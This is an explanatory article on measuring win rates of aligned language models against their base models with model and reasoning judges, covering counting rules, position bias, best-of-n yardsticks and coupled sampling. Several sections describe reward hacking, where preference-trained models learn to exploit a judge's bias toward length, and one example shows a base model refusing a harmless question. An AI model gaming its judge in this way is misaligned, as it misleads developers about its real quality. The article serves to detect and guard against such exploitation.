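# Win-rate evaluation of aligned language models with a reasoning model as judge, and how to guard against exploitation of the judge

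## What a win rate measures and why a model does the judging

A win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that one language model wins against another. Researchers give both models the same prompts and ask a judge which answer to each prompt is better. The judge used to be a person, but since 2023 it has increasingly been another language model, which works faster and costs far less. Researchers often use win rates to check whether a round of training has improved a model, in which case the natural opponent is the same model before that training.

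### Preference training and the missing answer key

Pre-training teaches a language model to predict the next word of internet text, which is not enough to make it a helpful assistant. Developers use preference training to make it more helpful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the new model's answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which is higher for answers the contractors would probably like. Finally, reinforcement learning gradually adjusted the language model toward answers with higher numbers.

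Some later recipes omit the separate reward model, and others replace the contractors with a language model that compares or scores the answers. The checkpoint a recipe starts from is called the base model, even if it already follows instructions, and the result is the aligned model. OpenAI's base model already followed instructions because it had been trained on the example answers.

A rising reward does not prove that training worked, because training optimizes that reward directly. Evaluation needs a separate measure, but many chatbot tasks have no answer key. A program can check a multiple-choice answer but not a travel blog post about Hawaii, which is one of the tasks in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023). Older automatic metrics count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, but nobody can collect enough references to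 cover all the good posts on that topic.

Human raters do not provide an answer key either. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment in this kind of training, found significant disagreement even between labelers who understood the task in much the same way. Comparing two answers is easier because a rater can see that one is worse without knowing what the ideal answer looks like, but raters still disagree.

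### One comparison, and several hundred

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the whole procedure with a comparison of LLaMA-13B, a model straight from pre-training, and Vicuna-13B, which they made by fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on conversations. The user first asked a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA repeated, in slightly different words, that the money supply increases. Vicuna wrote a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, chose Vicuna's answer, which it described as relevant and accurate.

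The verdict is surely right, but the praise for accuracy is wrong. In Vicuna's answer, interest rates rise when the Fed buys bonds, but such purchases actually push rates down. A verdict of "better" only compares two answers, so it can be correct even when the winning answer contains a plain mistake that the judge has missed.

The win rate comes from repeating this comparison over many prompts. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) defined it as the percentage of times that raters prefer the evaluated model's output to a reference model's, and assembled 805 instructions for measuring it. Formulas differ in how they treat ties and the order of the two answers, but in all of them 50% means that the judge preferred neither model overall. The win rate ignores how much better the preferred answer is, so a model that is slightly better on every prompt can score 100%, while one that is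 far better on half the prompts and slightly worse on the rest scores 50%.

### Why the base model is the opponent

A win rate depends on both models being compared. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when OpenAI added a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, even though InstructGPT had not changed.

The base model is the obvious opponent for measuring what the training did, because it shares the aligned model's architecture, pre-training and most of its knowledge. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) compares every aligned model with its own base model because this "isolates the utility gained by preference alignment", and adds that the result is especially easy to interpret for small models. A small model has very little room to show progress against a strong opponent. In *Length-Controlled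 AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, won 2.6% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. A round of training could improve such a model a good deal without raising that number much.

However, training may add something other than what its designers intended. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on only about 3,000 good conversations. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 35.2 to 37.3, while GPT-4's grades for its conversation rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. They interpreted this as evidence that a small dataset can quickly teach a style that GPT-4 rates highly, and that humans roughly like too, while teaching the model hardly any new facts. In a comparison with the base model, the entire rise in GPT-4's grades would have counted as a gain from training. This training was plain imitation with no preference step,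 but the point carries over.

### From human raters to model judges

The early work used human raters throughout. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warned that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labelers whose preferences trained it, because training rewards the model for exploiting quirks of the labeling process. The method still has this problem. As a precaution, Ouyang and colleagues recruited a second group of labelers who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group.

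Human comparison is slow and expensive, however, and a developer may want to evaluate every checkpoint. *AlpacaFarm* used language models instead, at $6 per thousand comparisons, about a fiftieth of the price of crowdworkers. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other (66%).

A month later, Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic case for using a model as judge. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories from roleplay to mathematics, and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. They also opened Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone could put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters in 85% of cases, and the raters agreed with each other in 81%. These figures helped make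 model judges respectable, but they exclude ties and cases where GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers swapped places. With ties included and the inconsistent verdicts counted as ties, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% among humans. Agreement also depended on how evenly matched the two models were, rising from 70% for close pairs, which can include an aligned model and its base model, to nearly 100% for lopsided ones.

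Two further benchmarks made this kind of evaluation routine. AlpacaEval grew out of *AlpacaFarm* and kept its 805 instructions. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, which uses 500 difficult prompts filtered from 200,000 on Chatbot Arena and costs $20 for each model evaluated. The table shows how the three benchmarks work. Its last column gives the correlation between each benchmark's ranking of 20 leading models and the ranking by human votes on Chatbot Arena, as measured by Li and colleagues.

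| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Judge's output | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 two-part questions | other models, or none | a verdict, or a grade out of 10 | 89.9% |
| AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | 805 instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | probability that the evaluated model's answer is better | 91.9% |
| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult prompts | an early GPT-4 | five-point preference, in both orders | 93.2% |

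Arena-Hard's more widely quoted figure of 98.6% applies after adjusting both the judge's verdicts and the human votes for length and formatting. The 2024 paper by Dubois and colleagues also reports a higher figure for its own benchmark, 98% over 38 models. The choice of models probably accounts for part of the gap, since a ranking is easier to reproduce when the models differ more in quality. More importantly, all of these figures are correlations between rankings of many models. A judge can put 20 chatbots in nearly the right order and still be unreliable when comparing an aligned model with the checkpoint it came from.

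The 2023 agreement figures also cover only one judge and one sort of question, and newer figures vary widely with the task. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) compared a trained model with its baseline using a judge from DeepSeek, and had a human expert review 100 of the comparisons. The expert and the judge picked opposite winners in nine. In *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), a DeepSeek judge ranked four answers by how well they would suit a described persona. It agreed with human raters on 53.7% of pairs, and the confidence interval (49.6% to 57.8%) includes the 50% expected by chance. The human raters also disagreed a lot among themselves, so the judge was not necessarily at fault, but the 85% figure should not be assumed to hold for a task like this.

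### Why reasoning models looked like better judges

Early judges were weak at grading mathematics, as Zheng and colleagues documented. They gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions with answers from LLaMA and Vicuna, in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. In at least one case, GPT-4 could solve the problem when it saw the question alone, but the answers it was grading misled it. The failures dropped to 6 when the prompt told GPT-4 to work out its own solution before grading, and to 3 when the team had it solve the problem separately and then pasted that solution into the judging prompt.

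Better general models did not fix this. GPT-4o scored 56.57 overall with the Arena-Hard judging prompt on *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for testing judges. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) found that judges at the time often failed to penalize factual errors and struggled with questions that require complex reasoning.

Reasoning models seemed well suited to the problem. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, which it learns to do through reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained the model of that name, released in January 2025. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero, the experimental precursor, for correct final answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems and for a tidy format, but did not constrain how it reached those answers. During training, the chains of thought grew longer, and the model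 began to check and revise its own steps. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A judge that reasons before giving a verdict might check whether an answer is correct before rewarding its presentation. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to sort 9.01, 9.9 and 9.11 in descending order. One answer is a bare list in the right order, and the other is a neat full sentence in the wrong order. An ordinary judge picks the sentence, while a judge that reasons first works out that 9.9 is larger than 9.11. The example doesn't show how much reasoning improves accuracy, which has to be measured. R1 also had practical advantages. Anyone could download it, so a laboratory could keep one fixed version of its judge and did not have to send its data to another company. Researchers could also read the chain of thought when a verdict looked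 odd.

Not all evaluations use a reasoning judge. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) used a much newer DeepSeek model, V4-Flash, but restricted its output to a single letter, A or B, with no written reasoning.

### Noise, bias and exploitation

Three kinds of error can make a win rate wrong, and they need different remedies.

Random variation is the most familiar source of error in a win rate. A judge may return a different verdict when given the same two answers again, particularly if they are close in quality, and a different set of prompts would have produced a somewhat different win rate. Using more prompts and repeating the judging reduces this error.

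Repeating the judgments doesn't remove a stable bias, because it pushes verdicts the same way every time. The AlpacaEval experiments of 2024 compared GPT-4 Turbo with its own ordinary answers, which gives a 50% win rate by construction. Its win rate fell to 22.9% when it was told to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. Judging every pair a hundred times would only have made those two estimates more precise.

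Exploitation occurs when training rewards a model for appealing to the judge's bias. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce outputs that score well without having the quality that the score stands for. Reward hacking is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, longer answers may well be better on average at first, so length predicts human preference. When developers then optimize against a judge that favors length, answers get longer without necessarily getting better, and length becomes a weaker predictor. When Dubois and colleagues corrected AlpacaEval for length, open-source models that had been through preference training dropped the most places in the ranking. The team cautiously interpreted this as consistent with those models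 having exploited the bias.

This risk exists in current practice because the same kind of judge is now often used for both training and evaluation. *FairJudge* (2026) describes model judges as a practical paradigm for evaluation and preference training. DeepSeek-R1 is an example. To build the reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had an earlier model compare pairs of answers, using the Arena-Hard prompt format. The company applied preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because it had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. Over that stage, the model's length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and its Arena-Hard score from 75.6 to 92.3, while its MMLU score stayed at about 91. These scores alone cannot show whether R1 became much more pleasant to use, which was the aim, or learned what judges like.

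Comparing the aligned model with its base model makes exploitation of the judge harder to detect. If both models wrote equally long answers, a judge's bias toward length would roughly cancel out. But only the aligned model was trained with rewards for answers a judge prefers, so any exploit it learned in that training counts fully toward its win rate.

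## Setting up the comparison and counting wins

Every step of a win-rate evaluation, from selecting the prompts to adding up the verdicts, involves choices that papers often mention only in an appendix. In the worked example below, different ways of adding up the same verdicts give results more than 20 points apart.

### From prompts to anonymous pairs

The test prompts should not appear in the training data, because the aligned model may have learned good answers to the training prompts specifically. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed prompts that appeared in both their training and test data, and kept 256 prompts for testing.

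Even without duplicates, test prompts resemble training prompts if both come from the same dataset. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) started from LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model that fills in a masked answer over many steps instead of writing from left to right. They trained one aligned model on each of two datasets of answers labelled good or bad, and tested each model on held-out prompts from its own dataset. The aligned models had win rates of 65.9% and 62.3% against the base model. LLaDA-1.5, a related model trained on about 350,000 preference pairs from other sources, had win rates of 57.2% and 60.3% on the same prompts. Jindal and colleagues warn that this is not a like-for-like comparison, and familiarity with the kind of prompt could explain some of the gap. Testing on an outside set too, such as AlpacaEval,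 would help show how much.

Both models should generate their answers under the same decoding settings, which control how a model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) from the probabilities it computes. Jindal and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so the model always picks the most probable token, and limited both models to 512 tokens. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* also uses temperature 0, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, on the grounds that any difference between the answers then comes from training rather than chance. However, this tests only one answer per prompt, while many chatbots sample their answers at random and may give a worse one the next time.

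A comparison can be unfair even when both models run with the same settings. A model that has only been pre-trained may not respond to a bare question with an answer, which is partly why GPT-3 did better against InstructGPT when its prompt included worked examples. Jindal and colleagues largely avoided this problem because their base model already followed instructions, and they put the prompts for both models in the same chat format.

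The judge should see the two answers without the models' names. In the *Divergence* evaluation, GPT-4.1 mini ranked two anonymous answers. Its instructions were to prioritize correctness, relevance, clarity and following the request, and not to prefer an answer merely for being longer. Even without names, the judge can still react to an aligned model's habits of phrasing and layout.

Finally, the judge should see each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. Some judges favor an answer because of its position (a later section covers how strongly), and you can't tell from a single verdict whether that happened. Swapping doubles the number of judgments. The *Divergence* protocol doesn't mention swapping. Jindal and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both did it, but the two groups counted the results differently.

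### Counting verdicts that disagree

The usual formula counts a tie as half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

Jindal and colleagues call this the adjusted win rate. Rearranging it shows what it measures:

win rate = 50% + ½ × (percentage of wins − percentage of losses)

When a tie counts as half a win, the win rate depends only on the margin between wins and losses. The reported 65.9% means that the aligned model's wins exceeded its losses by about 32% of all prompts. It might have won 32% and lost none, with the rest tied, or won 66% and lost 34%. Both cases give the same win rate, but in the second the model would give a worse answer than its predecessor to about a third of prompts.

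The formula takes one outcome per prompt, but judging in both orders produces two verdicts. Jindal and colleagues counted a win only if the same model won in both orders, and recorded everything else as a tie. Fu and colleagues instead scored each order separately, giving 1 point to the preferred answer and 0 to the other, or half a point to each for a tie, and then added up the points. The model with the higher total got a full win, and equal totals gave each model half a win.

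Both rules give each model half a win when the judge picks opposite winners in the two orders. They differ when the judge prefers one answer in one order and calls a tie in the other. Fu and colleagues sum the scores and count this as a full win, by 1.5 points to 0.5, while Jindal and colleagues count it as a tie. If 20 prompts in 100 end this way in the aligned model's favor and 10 in the base model's, the summing rule gives the aligned model a win rate 5 percentage points higher than the other rule does. If the judge cannot declare a tie, the two rules always give the same result.

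Another option is to discard pairs with inconsistent verdicts, as Zheng and colleagues did when they measured agreement with human raters. The same rule works for win rates, which then cover only the pairs the judge decided consistently.

An example with 100 prompts and a judge that never declares a tie shows how much the choice matters. The aligned model wins 40 prompts in both orders, and the base model wins 25 in both. On the remaining 35, the judge picks whichever answer comes first.

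| Counting rule | Calculation | Win rate of the aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Count a split as half a win | (40 + 17.5) / 100 | 57.5% |
| Discard the splits | 40 / 65 | 61.5% |
| Count only double wins | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Use one order, aligned model always first | (40 + 35) / 100 | 75% |
| Use one order, base model always first | 40 / 100 | 40% |

When only double wins count, the aligned model scores 40% and the base model 25%, so the aligned model won clearly more often. Under this rule 50% is no longer the neutral point, and a reader who doesn't know the rule will mistake the 40% for a defeat.

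Discarding splits keeps 50% neutral, but it exaggerates small differences when most pairs are split. If the aligned model won 7 prompts in both orders, the base model won 3, and the other 90 were split, discarding the splits would give the aligned model a win rate of 70%. Counting them as half-wins would give 52%, which describes two nearly equal models much better.

The last two rows use the same answers and the same judge, yet they differ by 35 points. Showing each pair once, in random order, also avoids this problem and needs half as many judgments. In the example, it gives 57.5% on average. However, the result of any single run depends partly on which pairs got which order, and it doesn't show that the judge was following position on 35 of the prompts.

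Counting a split as half a win seems the best default, but it gives the same score whether the judge rates the answers equally good or strongly favors one position. A paper can easily separate these cases by reporting the number of double wins, double losses, declared ties and splits, which also lets readers apply whichever scoring rule they prefer.

Stricter requirements for a win usually turn more results into ties and pull the win rate toward 50%. Jindal and colleagues also had a second OpenAI model judge the pairs, and counted a win only when both judges preferred the same answer in both orders. On the first dataset, the win rate was 65.9% with one judge, 63.8% with the other, and 63.1% under the combined rule. On the second dataset, the corresponding rates were 62.3%, 62.2% and 61.4%. The rates fell because the combined rule left fewer wins and losses to count, not because the aligned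 models had become worse.

### What the opponent does to the number

A weak opponent pushes the win rate toward 100%, which makes it hard to tell good training from excellent training. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* applies one version of its training method to several base models that had not been trained to follow instructions. The aligned 3-billion-parameter Llama model beat its base 94.8% of the time, while the aligned 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat its base only 55.3% of the time.

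These figures come from different opponents, so they don't show that the smaller aligned model is better. They don't even show that training taught it more, because some of its opponent's answers may have been very easy to beat. The paper prints a few answers from another small base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, including two that almost any relevant paragraph would beat. In one, the model refused to discuss why many scientists don't believe in God or Satan. In the other, it was asked whether JavaScript is a front-end or back-end language and replied with a single sentence calling it front-end, although JavaScript also runs on servers.

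The win rate also depends on which stage of training the opponent comes from. Fu and colleagues first fine-tuned Gemma2-2B on good answers for two passes through the data, then used the resulting model as both the starting point for reinforcement learning and the opponent. Their win rate therefore excludes the effect of fine-tuning. If the opponent had been the original Gemma2-2B, the win rate would have included the effects of both stages, and readers could easily have credited all of it to reinforcement learning.

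A win rate is easier to interpret when other answers are judged against the same opponent. Jindal and colleagues also had the judge compare the answers labelled good and bad in their test data with the base model's answers. On the first dataset, the good answers won 70.1% and the bad ones 47.3%. On the second, they won 61.6% and 40.0%. The aligned model won 62.3% on the second dataset, about level with the good answers, which suggests that a much higher score there would have deserved a closer look.

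A fixed strong reference, such as the GPT-4 Turbo answers that AlpacaEval uses, makes win rates comparable across papers even when the aligned models started from different bases. The prompts, judge and counting rule must also be the same. But small models score close to zero against a strong reference, which makes them hard to tell apart, so there is good reason to report their win rates against their base models as well.

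Win rates against a common opponent still don't determine who would win a direct match. Preferences are transitive if A beating B and B beating C guarantees that A beats C, and win rates need not have this property. Suppose the judge ranks the answers of three models on three prompts as follows:

- prompt 1: A, then B, then C
- prompt 2: B, then C, then A
- prompt 3: C, then A, then B

A beats B on two of the three prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. The judge is consistent on each prompt, and the cycle appears only in the totals. A judge can also be inconsistent within one prompt, for example if it detects an error when comparing A with C but misses it when comparing A with B.

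*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found on AlpacaEval that model judges have non-transitive preferences, and that the ranking of models depends on which model serves as the common opponent. Comparing every pair of models and then fitting a Bradley–Terry model produced rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's. A Bradley–Terry model gives each model a single strength and predicts the result of a comparison from the difference between the two models' strengths.

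This matters most when training goes through several rounds. Even if each checkpoint beats the one before it, the last may not beat the first, particularly if the margins are small. A direct comparison of the two is worth running.

### Best of n as a yardstick

A 75% win rate is hard to judge. One way is to calculate how often the base model's best response from several attempts would beat a single response from the same model.

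If the judge picks the best of n answers from the base model and then compares it with one more base-model answer to the same prompt, the selected answer wins with probability n/(n + 1). All n + 1 answers come from the same source, so each is equally likely to be the best, and the extra answer is best with probability 1/(n + 1).

The same result follows from the formula for ranked answers in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*. Let u be the share of base answers that the judge ranks below a given answer. For one random base answer, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and for the best of n it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. An answer beats another random base answer with probability u, so the win rate is the integral of n·uⁿ⁻¹·u from 0 to 1, which is n/(n + 1).

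The best of 3 therefore wins 75% of the time and the best of 9 wins 90%. Conversely, a win rate w corresponds to n = w/(1 − w), the odds of winning. Jindal and colleagues' win rates of 65.9% and 62.3% correspond to n of about 1.9 and 1.7, so the aligned models won slightly less often than the better of two base answers would have.

By the same yardstick, a few percentage points mean more near the top of the scale. The two main versions of the *Divergence* method won 88.3% and 94.8% against the 3-billion-parameter Llama base, a gap of 6.5 points that corresponds to going from the best of 7.5 to the best of 18. Against the 8-billion-parameter base they won 51.2% and 55.3%, a gap of 4.1 points that raises n only from 1.05 to 1.24.

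The result holds for any prompt and any spread of quality, but it does rest on several assumptions:

- The judge ranks all the answers consistently, and uses the same criterion to select the best of n as it does in the final comparison.
- The n + 1 answers are independent random samples from the base model. At temperature 0 they would all be identical, so the conversions above for greedy answers are only a rough guide.
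- No two answers tie. With half-wins for ties, the best of n scores somewhat less than n/(n + 1).

Random errors by the judge also distort the conversion. If the judge reversed one verdict in ten at random, the best of 9 would win 82% of the time instead of 90%, and a reader would mistake it for the best of 4.6.

More importantly, the yardstick measures success by the judge's own criterion. If a judge scored answers only by length, the longest of three base answers would beat a fresh one 75% of the time without any training. A win rate of 75% therefore means that training shifted the answers as far, by the judge's criterion, as picking the highest-ranked of three base answers would have. Whether that shift is an improvement depends on what the judge rewards.

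### Giving both models the same luck

The best-of-n calculation assumes independent samples, and researchers normally generate answers independently when they don't use temperature 0. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out that if someone unknowingly compared two identical copies of a model with independent sampling, the copies would often give different answers, and it could take many samples to establish that neither was better.

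Their alternative, coupled generation, makes both models sample with the same random numbers. To choose a token, the sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. When both models use the same random numbers and assign the same probabilities, they choose the same token, so two identical copies of a model always produce the same answer. Coupling changes how the two models' answers are paired, but not how likely each model is to give a particular answer. In practice, it means running both models with the same random seed, which takes no extra computation. The models need to share a vocabulary, as an aligned model and its base usually do.

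On tests with an answer key, coupling reduces the number of samples needed when the two models tend to succeed or fail together, because much of the random variation then cancels out. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on college computer science questions. With coupling, they needed 40% fewer samples to estimate the difference in accuracy equally well, and up to 75% fewer for more similar models.

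A further experiment tested coupling with GPT-4o as the judge. Six Llama models answered 500 questions from Chatbot Arena users, with 10 random seeds each, and GPT-4o compared the answers and could declare ties. One model was the ordinary 8-billion-parameter version, and three others were compressed copies that store its parameters less precisely. Coupling increased ties between the 8-bit copy and the original by 24%, and between the 8-bit copy and the other two compressed copies by 11% and 15%.

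Win rates fell with coupling because ties replaced some of the wins. Averaged over all opponents, the original's win rate dropped from 38.6% to 36.7% and the 8-bit copy's from 38.3% to 35.6%. These two models had shared first place with independent sampling because the difference between them was too small to separate them, but the original ranked first alone with coupling. The win rate of the smallest model, which resembled the others least, barely changed (16.6% to 16.5%).

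These win rates count only outright wins, which explains much of the effect. Corvelo Benz and colleagues describe a simple case where a prompt has two possible answers, one better than the other. Suppose one model gives the better answer 90% of the time and the other 80%. With independent sampling, the stronger model wins 18% of comparisons and loses 8%. With coupling, it wins 10% and never loses, because it gives the better answer whenever the weaker model does. The margin is 10 points in both cases, so counting each tie as half a win gives the stronger model a 55% win rate either way.

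With three or more models, counting only wins can even reverse a ranking. In another of their examples, there are two prompts, again with two possible answers each:

| Model | Better answer, prompt 1 | Better answer, prompt 2 | Average win rate, independent | Average win rate, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| B | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| C | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

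Model A gives the better answer most often overall, but it ranks last with independent sampling and first with coupling. It always answers the second prompt correctly, but earns few outright wins there because its rivals nearly always do too, resulting in ties. Corvelo Benz and colleagues take such reversals as a sign that randomness in generation can distort rankings. But the counting method also contributes, since counting ties as half-wins gives the order A, C, B in this example under both kinds of sampling.

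The proof of that equality covers only prompts with two possible one-token answers. Open-ended answers can differ in many ways, and coupling might change the margin there as well. The experiment also did not compare a model before and after preference training, although Corvelo Benz and colleagues expect coupling to help most with closely related models, such as fine-tuned versions of the same one. Heavy training could change an aligned model's probabilities so much that sharing random numbers with its base helps little. Using the same seeds for both models takes no extra work, so a researcher who samples answers may as well do it, and should report the ties along with the wins.

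## Using a reasoning model as the judge

An evaluator gets one verdict from a reasoning judge by sending it a prompt, letting it write a chain of thought and a conclusion, and running a short program to extract the verdict from the text. Each step can fail, and some failures can't be detected from the final win rate.

### From the prompt to the verdict

A judge prompt contains the user's request, the two answers under neutral labels, the comparison criteria and the required verdict format. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* prints a typical one. Under this prompt, the judge must decide which response follows the user's instructions better and is more "helpful, correct, coherent and appropriately detailed", while ignoring length, order and stylistic flourishes. It must output only the letter A or B, so it can't declare a tie. The prompt doesn't rank its criteria, so when one answer is more accurate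 and the other more detailed, the outcome depends on how the judge weighs the two.

A reasoning judge needs a prompt that lets it reason before giving a verdict. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for putting its reasoning between a pair of tags and its answer after them. R1 separates the two in the same way.

Huang and colleagues give an example of the judge's output for a request to sort the words of "I like to play chess" alphabetically. One answer gives the correct order, and the other swaps the last two words. The judge identifies the swap in its chain of thought, then concludes that the first answer is better. Their prompt template requires the judge to state this conclusion in a fixed sentence that names the better response and gives the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3, in double square brackets.

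The judge gives its verdict in a fixed sentence so that a parser can extract it. The parser should discard everything up to the tag that closes the chain of thought and search only what follows. The chain of thought may favor one response for several paragraphs before a check reverses the conclusion, so a parser that searches the whole output for the first "Response A is better" will sometimes record a verdict that was later reversed.

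### Sampling settings

Evaluators often set a judge's temperature to 0 so that the same input gives the same verdict. For R1, DeepSeek advises against this and recommends a temperature of about 0.6. Its own tests used that temperature with a top-p of 0.95 (which limits sampling to the most probable tokens that together hold 95% of the probability) and a limit of 32,768 tokens. DeepSeek found that greedy decoding (generation at temperature 0) made results vary considerably from one checkpoint to the next and made long outputs repeat themselves more often, which can leave a judge stuck in a loop without reaching a verdict.

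Very high temperatures also cause problems. DeepSeek lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 for the last stage of R1's training because higher values made the text incoherent. Sampling can also produce different verdicts in two runs on the same pair of answers.

### Missing verdicts and wrong verdicts

If the judge reaches its token limit while still reasoning, it gives no verdict. R1's chains of thought can be very long, and Huang and colleagues clipped them to keep training affordable when they trained their own judge on them. A limit that is generous for an ordinary judge can therefore cut off a reasoning judge on a large share of prompts.

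Other outputs are complete but don't follow the required format. The judge may declare both answers good, or name a winner in words the parser doesn't recognize. Huang and colleagues trained their judge with a reward of one point for a correct verdict and a penalty of half a point for each badly formatted output.

An accuracy test can count a missing verdict as an error, as *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did in a comparison of 21 judges, but a win rate has no such obvious rule because it involves no correct verdicts. Suppose that an evaluation covers 1,000 prompts, the parser reads 920 verdicts, and the aligned model wins 552 of them, with no ties. Dropping the 80 missing verdicts gives a win rate of 60%, and counting them as ties gives 59.2%. The true figure could be anywhere from 55.2%, if the model would have lost all 80, to 63.2%, if it would have won them all.

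Dropping failed comparisons is harmless only if the failures are unrelated to which answer is better. That is doubtful, since a judge probably reasons longest about long answers and close comparisons, and aligned models often write longer answers than their base models. Recording a tie unless the verdicts from both answer orders agree also hides the problem, because an unreadable verdict then looks the same as a tie. It is better to raise the judge's output limit, rerun the failed comparisons, and report how many still fail.

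A verdict can also be readable but wrong because the judge made a mistake solving the task. Reasoning helps only if the judge's own solution is right. If that solution contains the same mistake as one of the answers, the judge will prefer that answer, and its chain of thought will look like careful verification. Anyone who spot-checks verdicts by reading the reasoning should therefore solve the task themselves first.

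### How much reasoning helps

The cleanest way to test whether reasoning helps a judge is to run the same model with reasoning on and off. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this with three small Qwen3 models in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They used RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with one answer labeled "better", and showed the judge each pair in both orders. They also tried to improve the non-reasoning judge with aids such as worked examples, a rubric, or a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

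The table shows accuracy in percent for the largest of the three models, which has 4 billion parameters. The last two columns are averages over the four categories, with computation measured relative to the plain judge.

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0× |
| Several verdicts combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0× |
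| Seven worked examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2× |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3× |
| Reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4× |
| Reasoning | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8× |

Reasoning raised the average by 10.5 points for less than twice the computation. Nearly all of the gain came from the Reasoning category and from Chat Hard, which contains comparisons with subtle differences. On ordinary chat, the judge without reasoning was already right 95% of the time. On safety, a rubric that spelled out what a correct refusal contains worked much better than reasoning, probably because safety labels follow a policy that the judge can't deduce through reasoning.

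The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety even with reasoning, which is worse than random guessing.

Jayarao and colleagues also measured how often the 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict after an irrelevant change. When the answers swapped places, it did so 83.4% of the time without reasoning and 91.3% with it. When another model padded the worse answer with extra words, consistency was 73.9% without reasoning and 83.5% with it, so padding still changed about one verdict in six even when the judge reasoned. Reasoning made little difference when an answer was falsely attributed to ChatGPT or a human expert, for example. Consistency then rose from 91.2% to 93.2% overall and fell slightly on Chat Hard.

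In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of comparison with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on RewardBench and two harder benchmarks, JudgeBench and RewardBench 2. The largest gains from reasoning were again in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, reasoning helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In the cases Zhang and colleagues examined, reasoning lowered accuracy when the chain of thought brought in considerations irrelevant to comparing the responses.

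Law appears to be closer to mathematics in this respect. On *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of legal answers, reasoning usually improved the judges, and the language they reasoned in made no consistent difference.

### How much reasoning is enough

Many newer models let the user choose how long they reason, and this setting can affect a judge's accuracy as much as the choice of model. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.57% on *JudgeBench* at low reasoning effort, 76.57% at medium and 80.86% at high.

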